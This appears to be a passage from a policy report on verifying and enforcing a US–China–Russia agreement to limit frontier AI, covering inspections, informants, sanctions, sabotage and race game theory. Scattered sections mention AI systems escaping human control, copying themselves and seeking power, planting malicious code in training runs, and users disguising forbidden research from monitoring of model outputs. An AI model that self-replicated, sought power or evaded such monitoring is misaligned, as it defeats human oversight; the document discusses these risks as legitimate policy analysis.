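Under the MIRI draft, each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, and the treaty body would track where they worked. Russia has some experience with a gentler version. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center, set up with American support, began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

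China and Russia could control their researchers more easily than the United States could control its own, because their courts rarely stop the security services from restricting someone's travel or work. This would help if a company or university group defied a ban that the government supported, but not if the government was running the forbidden project, because the officials reporting on the researchers' whereabouts would also be hiding them.

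American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, but the draft allows the researcher's home state to supervise the conversation. Few people in China or Russia would reveal a state secret with their own government's official in the room. In January 2003, the scientists whom UN inspectors asked to interview in Baghdad agreed to talk only with an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programs, so a refusal to talk privately is also poor evidence of guilt.

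Embedded auditors would watch an organization from inside, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Under the MIRI plan, a company such as OpenAI would stop developing new models and sell services based on existing ones, and auditors from both countries would make sure it did nothing else. Auditors in a Chinese laboratory could compare its staff, meetings and computer use with its declared work, but they would learn nothing about a project at another site.

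Even cooperative Western companies restrict what outsiders may see. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works for the AI testing organization METR, describes METR's review of risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and companies could remove material from the published report. One METR employee spent three weeks testing a company from inside and could not tell his manager how it was going. A treaty could give auditors much stronger rights, but a Chinese or Russian laboratory would have state secrets to protect as well as commercial ones.

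Scher suggests that AI software could review all code and report only violations, which would reveal less to foreigners. Someone would still have to prove that the software had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

The MIRI draft provides for inspections of suspected undeclared laboratories within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's governing council, up to 20 times a year in each country. But China could use its veto on the council to block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such an inspection, yet no state has ever requested one. Twenty-four hours is also plenty of time to delete files or carry a disk out of the building.

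Scher also proposes international search warrants, which would need a judge the host country had accepted. This would be especially difficult in Russia, because a 2020 constitutional amendment lets the country disregard decisions of international bodies that conflict with its constitution.

### Informants and the Soviet biological weapons program

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective way to find a secret project, because outsiders see so little of one. One model is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also cancel secrecy clauses in employment contracts, forbid retaliation and offer asylum to informants and their families.

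In China or Russia, most of these protections would depend on the government the informant was accusing. It could prosecute the informant for treason and deny that the case involved AI, and there would be no independent newspaper to investigate. Asylum is the only protection foreigners could provide on their own, and it helps only people who can leave, preferably with their families.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how long a state can keep such a secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and greatly expanded its program soon afterwards. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and turned anthrax, smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus into weapons.

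In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

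That history casts doubt on the earlier assumption that each insider has a 1 percent chance of talking each year. If 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose, one revealing defection in 16 years implies a rate of about 0.006 percent per person per year. At that rate, a project with 200 insiders would have about a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year, instead of 87 percent. One defection is weak evidence, though, and the figure of 1,000 is assumed. Chinese AI researchers also travel abroad far more freely than Soviet weapons scientists did, at least until their government puts them on a secret project.

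The case is strong evidence that Moscow was willing and able to break a treaty on a huge scale while publicly supporting it. It is weaker evidence that an AI agreement would fail, because the convention has no inspectors or procedure for routine checks, so nobody in the 1970s had the right to visit a Biopreparat laboratory. A covert AI project would have to obtain chips that other countries were tracking, though it might need far fewer people.

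### Keeping results secret

Governments could also accept that some research will continue and try to stop the results from spreading. Fischer and colleagues review the American legal tools for this. Secrecy orders let the government block publication of patent applications that would harm national security, but AI researchers usually publish their results online without waiting for a patent. A voluntary review of papers before publication would probably attract few participants. The strictest model is the rule for nuclear weapons, under which information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Many legal experts would consider such a rule for AI unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear rule is lawful, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

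China and Russia would face fewer legal obstacles to restricting research. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, and has restricted what researchers may publish about them. It could apply similar rules to AI papers, but that would make the agreement harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors routinely read scientific journals for signs of undeclared work, and foreign governments could do the same with Chinese AI papers only if Chinese researchers kept publishing.

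The United States has already tried to control a field that consists largely of mathematics. During the Cold War, it classified encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a license was a crime. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and other academics soon turned the idea into a practical system called RSA. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had already discovered an equivalent system in 1973. They kept it secret until 1997, but outsiders found the method independently within about four years of its discovery.

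The export rules became harder to defend as businesses and private citizens began to need encryption. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that quickly spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for years without bringing charges. Opponents printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to ridicule the rules. Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student, sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that computer code was protected speech. The US government lifted most of its restrictions in 2000.

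Because of the controls, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad for much of the 1990s, but the methods still spread, and AI methods spread at least as easily. However, no treaty supported the encryption rules, and foreign governments had no reason to enforce them. Encryption also runs on any computer, while a secret training method is of limited use without many chips. The legal defeat would have been very unlikely in China or Russia, so in this respect Beijing would have more reason to doubt that Washington could enforce a ban on publication than Washington would have to doubt Beijing.

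### Opening all research instead

The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes the opposite, which it calls total research transparency. Anyone could see what AI researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. The parties would discuss any work that worried them and could then agree to ban it.

Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Negotiators would not need to define every forbidden method in advance, because experts everywhere, including at competing companies, could examine a laboratory's work and object. This would avoid much of the trouble MIRI has in defining restricted research. It would also give inspectors in China many unpaid helpers who did not depend on Chinese courts or newspapers.

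Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that openness would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Openness would also help the covert projects discussed earlier and states outside the agreement. Russia could use every published improvement without accepting any limits, which would remove one of the main obstacles to its catching up. If the agreement then collapsed, laboratories in many countries would resume work with the best known methods.

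Total transparency would also be limited to the research that states had declared. A Chinese laboratory could publish everything it did while an undeclared team elsewhere read its papers and kept its own work secret.

Whether openness is worth this drawback depends on how much research the agreement allows. Plan A lets AI development continue slowly, so it needs a way to judge new methods as they appear. During a complete halt, there would be few legal discoveries to inspect, and publishing the companies' existing secrets would mostly help cheaters.

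### When AI systems do the research

All the measures aimed at researchers depend on AI research needing people. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence. In 2026, Scher wrote that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

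Many people inside the companies expect the same. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the letter implies that these companies are close to fully automating their research. The employees see this work every day, but they are judging what will happen in the near future, and their letter doesn't measure how much of the work AI systems already do.

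Automating AI research would weaken the enforcement methods that depend on people. A government could not stop progress by tracking 500 experts if copies of a model could replace them. A covert project would also need fewer staff, so it would have fewer potential informants. One copy of a large open-weight model fits on about 16 H100s, so 1,000 hidden chips could run around 60 copies, each working on many tasks at once.

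A covert project might still lack the chips to test so many ideas. Researchers disagree about how severe this limit is, and Scher notes that the question has no settled public answer. If *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is right that many improvements help only at large scale, even excellent automated researchers could make little progress on a small cluster. However, they would also be well suited to finding methods that work on small clusters.

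Monitoring an AI system is easier in some ways than monitoring a person. A company can record everything a model reads and writes without violating the model's privacy, and software can search the records for forbidden research. A treaty could also limit declared chips to approved models, or keep new models from becoming good researchers. Scher mentions a rule capping computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and users can disguise forbidden work as something else.

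None of these checks would work on undeclared chips. Once an open-weight Chinese model could do useful AI research, Russia and other states could run it without supervision. An agreement that took effect before then could still rely on the scarcity of human experts. With such a model available, Scher points out, a covert project would need only compute.

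## Responding to a violation by a nuclear-armed state

A government that considers breaking an AI agreement compares what it would gain if nobody noticed in time with what it would lose if somebody did. If the gain is G, the loss is C and the chance of timely detection is p, cheating does not pay when

pC > (1 − p)G.

This condition is slightly easier to satisfy than the simpler one given earlier, because it assumes that a cheater caught in time also loses the gain. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be 2.3 times the gain instead of 3.3 times.

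### A moderate gain and a decisive one

If Beijing expected a secret project to bring Chinese companies $100 billion in extra business, and sanctions would cost China $200 billion, cheating would become unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeded one third. That chance of detection is probably achievable for a large hidden data center.

Now suppose Beijing thinks the project would decide the balance of power for decades, and values it at $10 trillion, about half of China's yearly output. The same sanctions would deter Beijing only if the chance of detection were above 98 percent. The table shows how large the loss would have to be to deter Beijing at other chances of detection.

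| Chance of timely detection | Loss needed to deter a $100 billion gain | Loss needed to deter a $10 trillion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $233 billion | $23 trillion |
| 50 percent | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| 90 percent | $11 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 99 percent | $1 billion | $101 billion |

China sold about $440 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Even with a 90 percent chance of detection, losing all of that trade would not outweigh a decisive gain from violating the restrictions, so deterring China would require threatening something close to war.

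Beijing would also consider whether the other parties would carry out such a threat. If they respond to only half of the violations they detect, a 90 percent chance of detection means only a 45 percent chance of a response. The loss needed to deter a $10 trillion gain then rises from $1.1 trillion to $12.2 trillion. A larger threat may not help, because it is usually harder to believe.

The dollar figures are illustrative, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would not put a price on it. A study by RAND, an American research organization, found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, according to the newsletter Import AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants who believed in such an advantage wanted a more aggressive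 American response. The belief that advanced AI would be decisive therefore makes cheating most tempting, but when rivals share it, it also makes their threats of a severe response more credible, and war more likely if deterrence fails.

### Inspection, suspension and sanctions

Governments would probably start by demanding an inspection, which they can do within days. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and agreed to freeze its program only in October 1994. China might well refuse too, though a refusal would help Washington win support for stronger measures. In August 2022, Russia blocked American inspections of its nuclear forces from resuming after the pandemic, and six months later it suspended its participation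 in the New START treaty.

If the demand failed, the other parties could withdraw the benefits of the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which a violator could lose at once. The other parties could also stop observing the limits themselves. In June 2023, the United States responded to Russia's suspension of New START by withholding data on its own missiles and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. But governments can take much longer to respond. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 and left it only in 2019, whereas a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in 58 days.

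A return to unrestricted training would hurt China, because American companies have six to eight times as much compute. Russia would lose little, since it could not compete anyway. The threat to resume unrestricted training is believable because many people in Washington would be glad to do it, but carrying out the threat would end the restriction it was meant to protect.

Trade and chip sanctions can start just as quickly. The United States announced its main technology controls on Russia on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But sanctions take months or years to have an effect, and chips already delivered keep working, so new sanctions would not stop a training run in progress. China has far more trade to lose than Russia, which has been under such measures since 2022. Another round against Russia would add little unless it reached the country's Chinese suppliers.

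Sanctions deter better if the other side expects them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement of how the United States would respond, for instance with sanctions. The proposal concerns the theft of American models and attacks on American AI infrastructure, but a party to an AI agreement could prepare for violations in the same way.

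### China's hold on rare earths

China can retaliate against sanctions within weeks. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets, which go into cars, drones, missiles and hard disks. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May, Ford had stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

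China went further that October, ten days after Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, by announcing that foreign-made products containing even small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese license. The requirement was much like the American foreign direct product rule for chips. China paused these controls when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule.

The United States could eventually buy more rare earths from Australia and Canada or mine more at home, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China cut deliveries in 2010, and more than a decade later it still got over half of its rare earths from China. For the next few years, Western governments would have to expect broad sanctions on China to seriously damage their own industries. This makes the threat of sanctions less credible, especially for a violation that the public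 can't see.

Russia no longer has an equivalent, because it cut most of its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022 and European countries have since found other suppliers for most of what they lost.

### Cyberattacks and missiles

Sabotage could stop a training run that sanctions would not. Attackers may need months or years to get into a well-guarded network and study it, but they can then act in seconds. They might disable the cooling or quietly corrupt the model. Such an attack often works only once, because the victim repairs the flaw it exploited and may disconnect the cluster from outside networks.

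The damage could last longer if the victim no longer trusted its own model. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attacker could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. Delaney discusses Chinese attacks on American projects, but a Chinese general would have the same reason to distrust a model that American agents might have altered.

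China has many large clusters, so a single intrusion would probably delay only one project. Russia has few, so one attack could disable a large part of its capacity. But Russian hackers, who cut the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, could retaliate against Western utilities. Cyberattacks could also provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that American policy in 2018 left open that response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

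Missiles could destroy a known data center within hours of an order. Iran set a precedent in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but neither host country has nuclear weapons.

American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks on China. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a CNAS study drew wide criticism for suggesting them. The headline overstates the proposal. Stokes, who wrote it, said Washington should consider strikes if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. American agencies would first have to decide which sites to hit and which weapons to use, and weigh the danger of a larger war.

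### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for threatening sabotage is a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to have kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals, knowing this, would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to race.

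The argument also holds only if sabotage is relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a frontier project depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but spending time and money on them would slow its research.

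Researchers at RAND object that a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, which it would also have lost by stopping voluntarily. C in the deterrence condition is then close to zero, so the threat works only if detection and sabotage are almost certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection and reveals its intentions if it continues despite repeated warnings. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival down, but a much weaker argument that the rival would stop.

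The lack of a clear trigger is another problem. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a laboratory can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to retaliate if it is crossed, and that MAIM lacks the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line. They add that vague lines can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down its power grid. An agreement with a compute threshold would solve much of this problem, because 10^24 FLOP is a precise limit, but the parties would still have to detect that someone had crossed it.

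Wildeford and Delaney also expect a threatened state to bury its data centers or spread its training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree not to protect their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

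A government that waits for proof may find that the project is finished or out of reach, so it has a reason to strike early on poor evidence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single encounter between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in the model they sabotage each other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for milder steps. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it might take only days or weeks.

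Delaney has estimated how likely the theory is to hold, assuming that the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that even someone who takes the theory seriously would not rely on it.

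Delaney thinks the same reasoning could apply with the roles reversed, which is what matters for enforcing a limit on China. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, because it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Western governments should therefore expect Moscow to threaten other countries' AI projects as well as run its own.

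*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states might also use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency from each other, for example through automated code review of the kind Scher proposes. The other side would find this easier to accept than a demand for a complete halt.

### How much delay an attack would buy

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long attacks on AI hardware would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It starts with forecasts of each country's compute and of algorithmic progress, which depends on how much compute researchers have. It then removes the hardware that an attack would destroy and calculates how much later the country could train an AI system of a given capability. The model assumes that tighter export controls reduce China's share of the world's compute from 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of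 the attack.

| Attack | What it destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers | 50 to 90 percent of the country's compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Probably more than 90 percent of new chips for years | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much shorter once most of the needed chips are installed |
| Both | Existing compute and future supply | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
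| Both, with repeated attacks | Also 90 percent of new compute each month | The longest delay |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in these scenarios. The general estimate is a delay of one to five years, which would require hitting several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power. Attacks work best early, when governments have the least evidence that they are necessary.

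Destroying data centers achieves little because countries are adding compute so quickly. Suppose a country's stock of compute triples every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, after one year the country has only 30 percent less compute than it would have had without the attack, and after two years only 10 percent less. If the stock grows by only half each year, the shortfall is still 60 percent after one year and 40 percent after two. China would therefore recover much more slowly if export controls were working.

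In the model, the victim's government can also give 90 percent of the surviving compute to its leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading laboratory can even end up with more compute than it would have had otherwise, so a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire.

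China may centralize its chips before anyone attacks. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will respond to export controls by building clusters of more than 100,000 chips and hiding its strengths and weaknesses. Such clusters would be easier to hit, but an attacker would know less about what they were used for.

The model probably understates the delay. It covers only computing hardware and leaves out attacks on researchers. It also assumes that investors will keep paying for data centers after an enemy has shown it can destroy them. Finally, it assumes that algorithmic improvements help small clusters as much as large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest improvements need scale, losing the largest clusters would cause a longer delay than the model estimates. On the other hand, the results depend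 on a forecast that AI will soon speed up its own development, which nobody can test in advance.

An attack to enforce an agreement would differ from the modeled attacks. If the parties were tracking every new chip, a violator could not easily replace a destroyed cluster, so the attack might cause a much longer delay. There might also be only one or two hidden sites to hit. But the attacker would have to find them and strike before training was complete. Once training was complete, the AI system could be stored on a disk somewhere else, and destroying the building would achieve very little.

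### Iraq, Iran and nuclear-armed targets

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Such attacks have usually delayed a program and made it harder to watch. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then started a secret program to enrich uranium, and its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 within a decade. Some historians think the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. The program ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors dismantled it.

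Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for sabotaging a data center. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Sabotaging a training run might also delay it by months, and the victim would then know what to guard against.

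In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. By March 2026, Iran and the United States were fighting again. Under an AI agreement, a similar strike could do more harm by ending inspections than good by delaying the program, because chips are easier to hide than centrifuges.

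None of these targets had nuclear weapons, whereas China has about 600 warheads and Russia has more than 4,000. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, but decided against it even then. Today China could respond to an attack on its data centers by destroying American ones, and each side would have to guess whether the next strike would be nuclear.

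Countries with nuclear weapons can still be attacked. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed some of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional strikes. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had no nuclear weapons. An American attack to enforce a research limit would start a war between nuclear powers over a danger that many of the people at risk would not yet believe in.

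The case for force is weakest against Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and a small AI sector whose violation would take years to become dangerous. Against China, a limited cyberattack on a confirmed hidden project is conceivable and would probably delay it by some months. A missile attack would make sense only to a government convinced that letting the project continue was worse than a serious risk of nuclear war.

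### Making a violation less valuable

Governments can try to reduce what a cheater would gain instead of raising the penalty. If the chance of detection is 90 percent, lowering the expected gain from $10 trillion to $1 trillion lowers the loss needed to deter cheating from $1.1 trillion to $111 billion, which sanctions might plausibly inflict.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States and its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival who reached AGI first could not expect a quick and lasting victory. The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers protected their nuclear forces so that enough would survive a surprise attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

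A government can start building resilience without anyone's consent and without threatening to attack. Protected command systems and well-defended power grids would be useful even without an agreement. Resilience would do little against a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control, because that danger does not depend on which country wins the race. Protecting AI data centers would also make them harder to sabotage, so China could mistake a defensive measure for preparation to race.

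## What would bring Beijing and Moscow to accept limits

Threats and inspections can make cheating less attractive, but a government will sign an agreement only if it expects to do better under the agreement than in a race. For the United States and China, that depends on how dangerous they think AI is, how large the American lead is, and how long a winner would stay ahead.

### When racing pays

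Suppose each government gives 100 points to winning the AI race alone, 60 to both sides holding back, and zero to the other winning. A race may also end in a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control, which both score at zero. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first.

If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, and racing together is worth 45 each. The American result comes first in each cell:

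| Catastrophe 10 percent likely | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 90 |
| United States races | 90, 0 | 45, 45 |

The United States and China each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with 45 points, when they could have had 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worthless unless a penalty changes the payoffs.

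At a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the results are different:

| Catastrophe 50 percent likely | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 50 |
| United States races | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

Each side now prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but still prefers to race if the other races. In this situation, called a stag hunt, the main obstacle to restraint is doubt about what the other side will do. With these numbers, the United States would hold back if it were at least 71 percent sure that China would too. If it thought catastrophe 80 percent likely, it would need to be only 20 percent sure. Governments that fear catastrophe more can therefore accept weaker verification.

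With these values, the first game turns into the second when the perceived danger passes 40 percent. That threshold would fall to 20 percent for a government that scores extinction at minus 100 instead of zero because it considers extinction far worse than a rival's victory. It would also fall to 20 percent for a government that keeps extinction at zero but scores victory at 75 instead of 100 because it expects any victory to be temporary.

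The leader also has less to gain from an agreement than the follower. If the danger is 10 percent, a government that gives itself a 90 percent chance of winning expects 81 points from a two-sided race, so it would turn down an agreement worth 60 points even if both sides kept it perfectly. Its rival expects 9 points from the race and would gladly sign. If the danger is 50 percent, the leader expects only 45 points and also has a reason to sign.

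### How much caution a race allows

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013. Each team decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster depends on how much safety work it skipped. A team's enmity, e, is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

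Take two teams that know exactly how far apart they are. The leader is L months ahead, and full precautions would take T months. If the leader spends more than L/e months on them, the follower finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The leader therefore stops at L/e months, and the chance of disaster is

1 − L/(eT).

If the leader is seven months ahead, full precautions take 24 months and enmity is complete (e = 1), the leader takes seven months of precautions and the chance of disaster is 71 percent. If enmity is half as strong (e = 0.5), the leader can take 14 months, and the chance falls to 42 percent. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead matches the case of complete enmity. Anything that makes a rival's victory less frightening gives both sides more time for precautions.

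The model assumes that one team wins everything and that nobody can make agreements, inspect a rival or copy its work. Surprisingly, the danger in the model rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a follower that can see how close it is has more reason to gamble. Governments could therefore make the race more dangerous by exchanging information about their best AI models without agreeing on any limits, though this would not apply to information about whether someone is keeping to a limit.

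### What Beijing has said

China regulates mainly what companies offer to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to systems that an organization develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. Beijing can therefore hold back a release, but it has no general limit on training.

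Chinese statements for foreign audiences go further in describing AI's dangers. Beijing called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A government-backed standards committee warned in September 2024 that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump in November 2026, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

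None of these statements includes an offer to give up capability. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 recommends risk assessments and a larger role for the United Nations, but also more computing infrastructure and open-source cooperation. A month later, the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Beijing has not said it would accept a ceiling on the largest training runs, though it could do so and still pursue widespread adoption, which needs different models.

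Beijing has objected to chip controls much more consistently. The 2023 initiative opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. On November 12, 2026, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. When the US announced its rule on rented chips four days later, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

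### Would China sign and then evade?

Skeptics think Beijing gains from negotiating even if it never accepts a limit. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, said Xi's goal at the year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking." Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign a treaty and then break it.

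In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had started before the deal. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The agreement had no inspections, and relations had deteriorated badly by then.

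The record on ozone-destroying chemicals is more encouraging. Countries were supposed to have ended production of the refrigerant CFC-11 by 2010, but emissions began to rise again a few years later. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. After scientists reported the rise in 2018, Beijing cracked down on factories and emissions fell quickly. However, the violators were private companies whose business mattered little to the state, and the violation had lasted about five years. Hidden AI chips also release nothing into the air that neighboring countries could sample.

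The opposite view is that Beijing would welcome a slower race because it is behind. The payoffs above support this view, since the follower has the most to gain from a pause that both sides observe. China has about a sixth of America's computing power and no prospect of matching it this decade. Its AI policy also emphasizes spreading existing technology through the economy.

Two things weaken this argument. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this will put its chance of winning well above 10 percent. A freeze would also preserve the American lead. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that China has refused three-way talks on nuclear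 reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. By the same reasoning, it would resist a freeze on chip stocks.

Japan accepted an inferior position in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed it three tons of battleship for every five of Britain's or America's. Its navy resented the ratio, and Tokyo gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A common ceiling on training runs would be easier for Beijing to accept than a freeze on chips, because it would apply equally to China and the United States and require the United States to give up more.

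The evidence is consistent with a Chinese government that would accept a slower AI race if it could get one by giving up little, and that would test the limits of any agreement nobody was checking. Good verification is therefore more useful than guesses about China's sincerity.

### What Moscow wants

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2023 he argued that banning AI was impossible because it would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. Both remarks fit the first payoff table, but Russia has almost no chance of winning. A halt by the United States and China would let Russia narrow its gap with them without giving anything up, so it has good reasons to praise a halt and little reason to join one.

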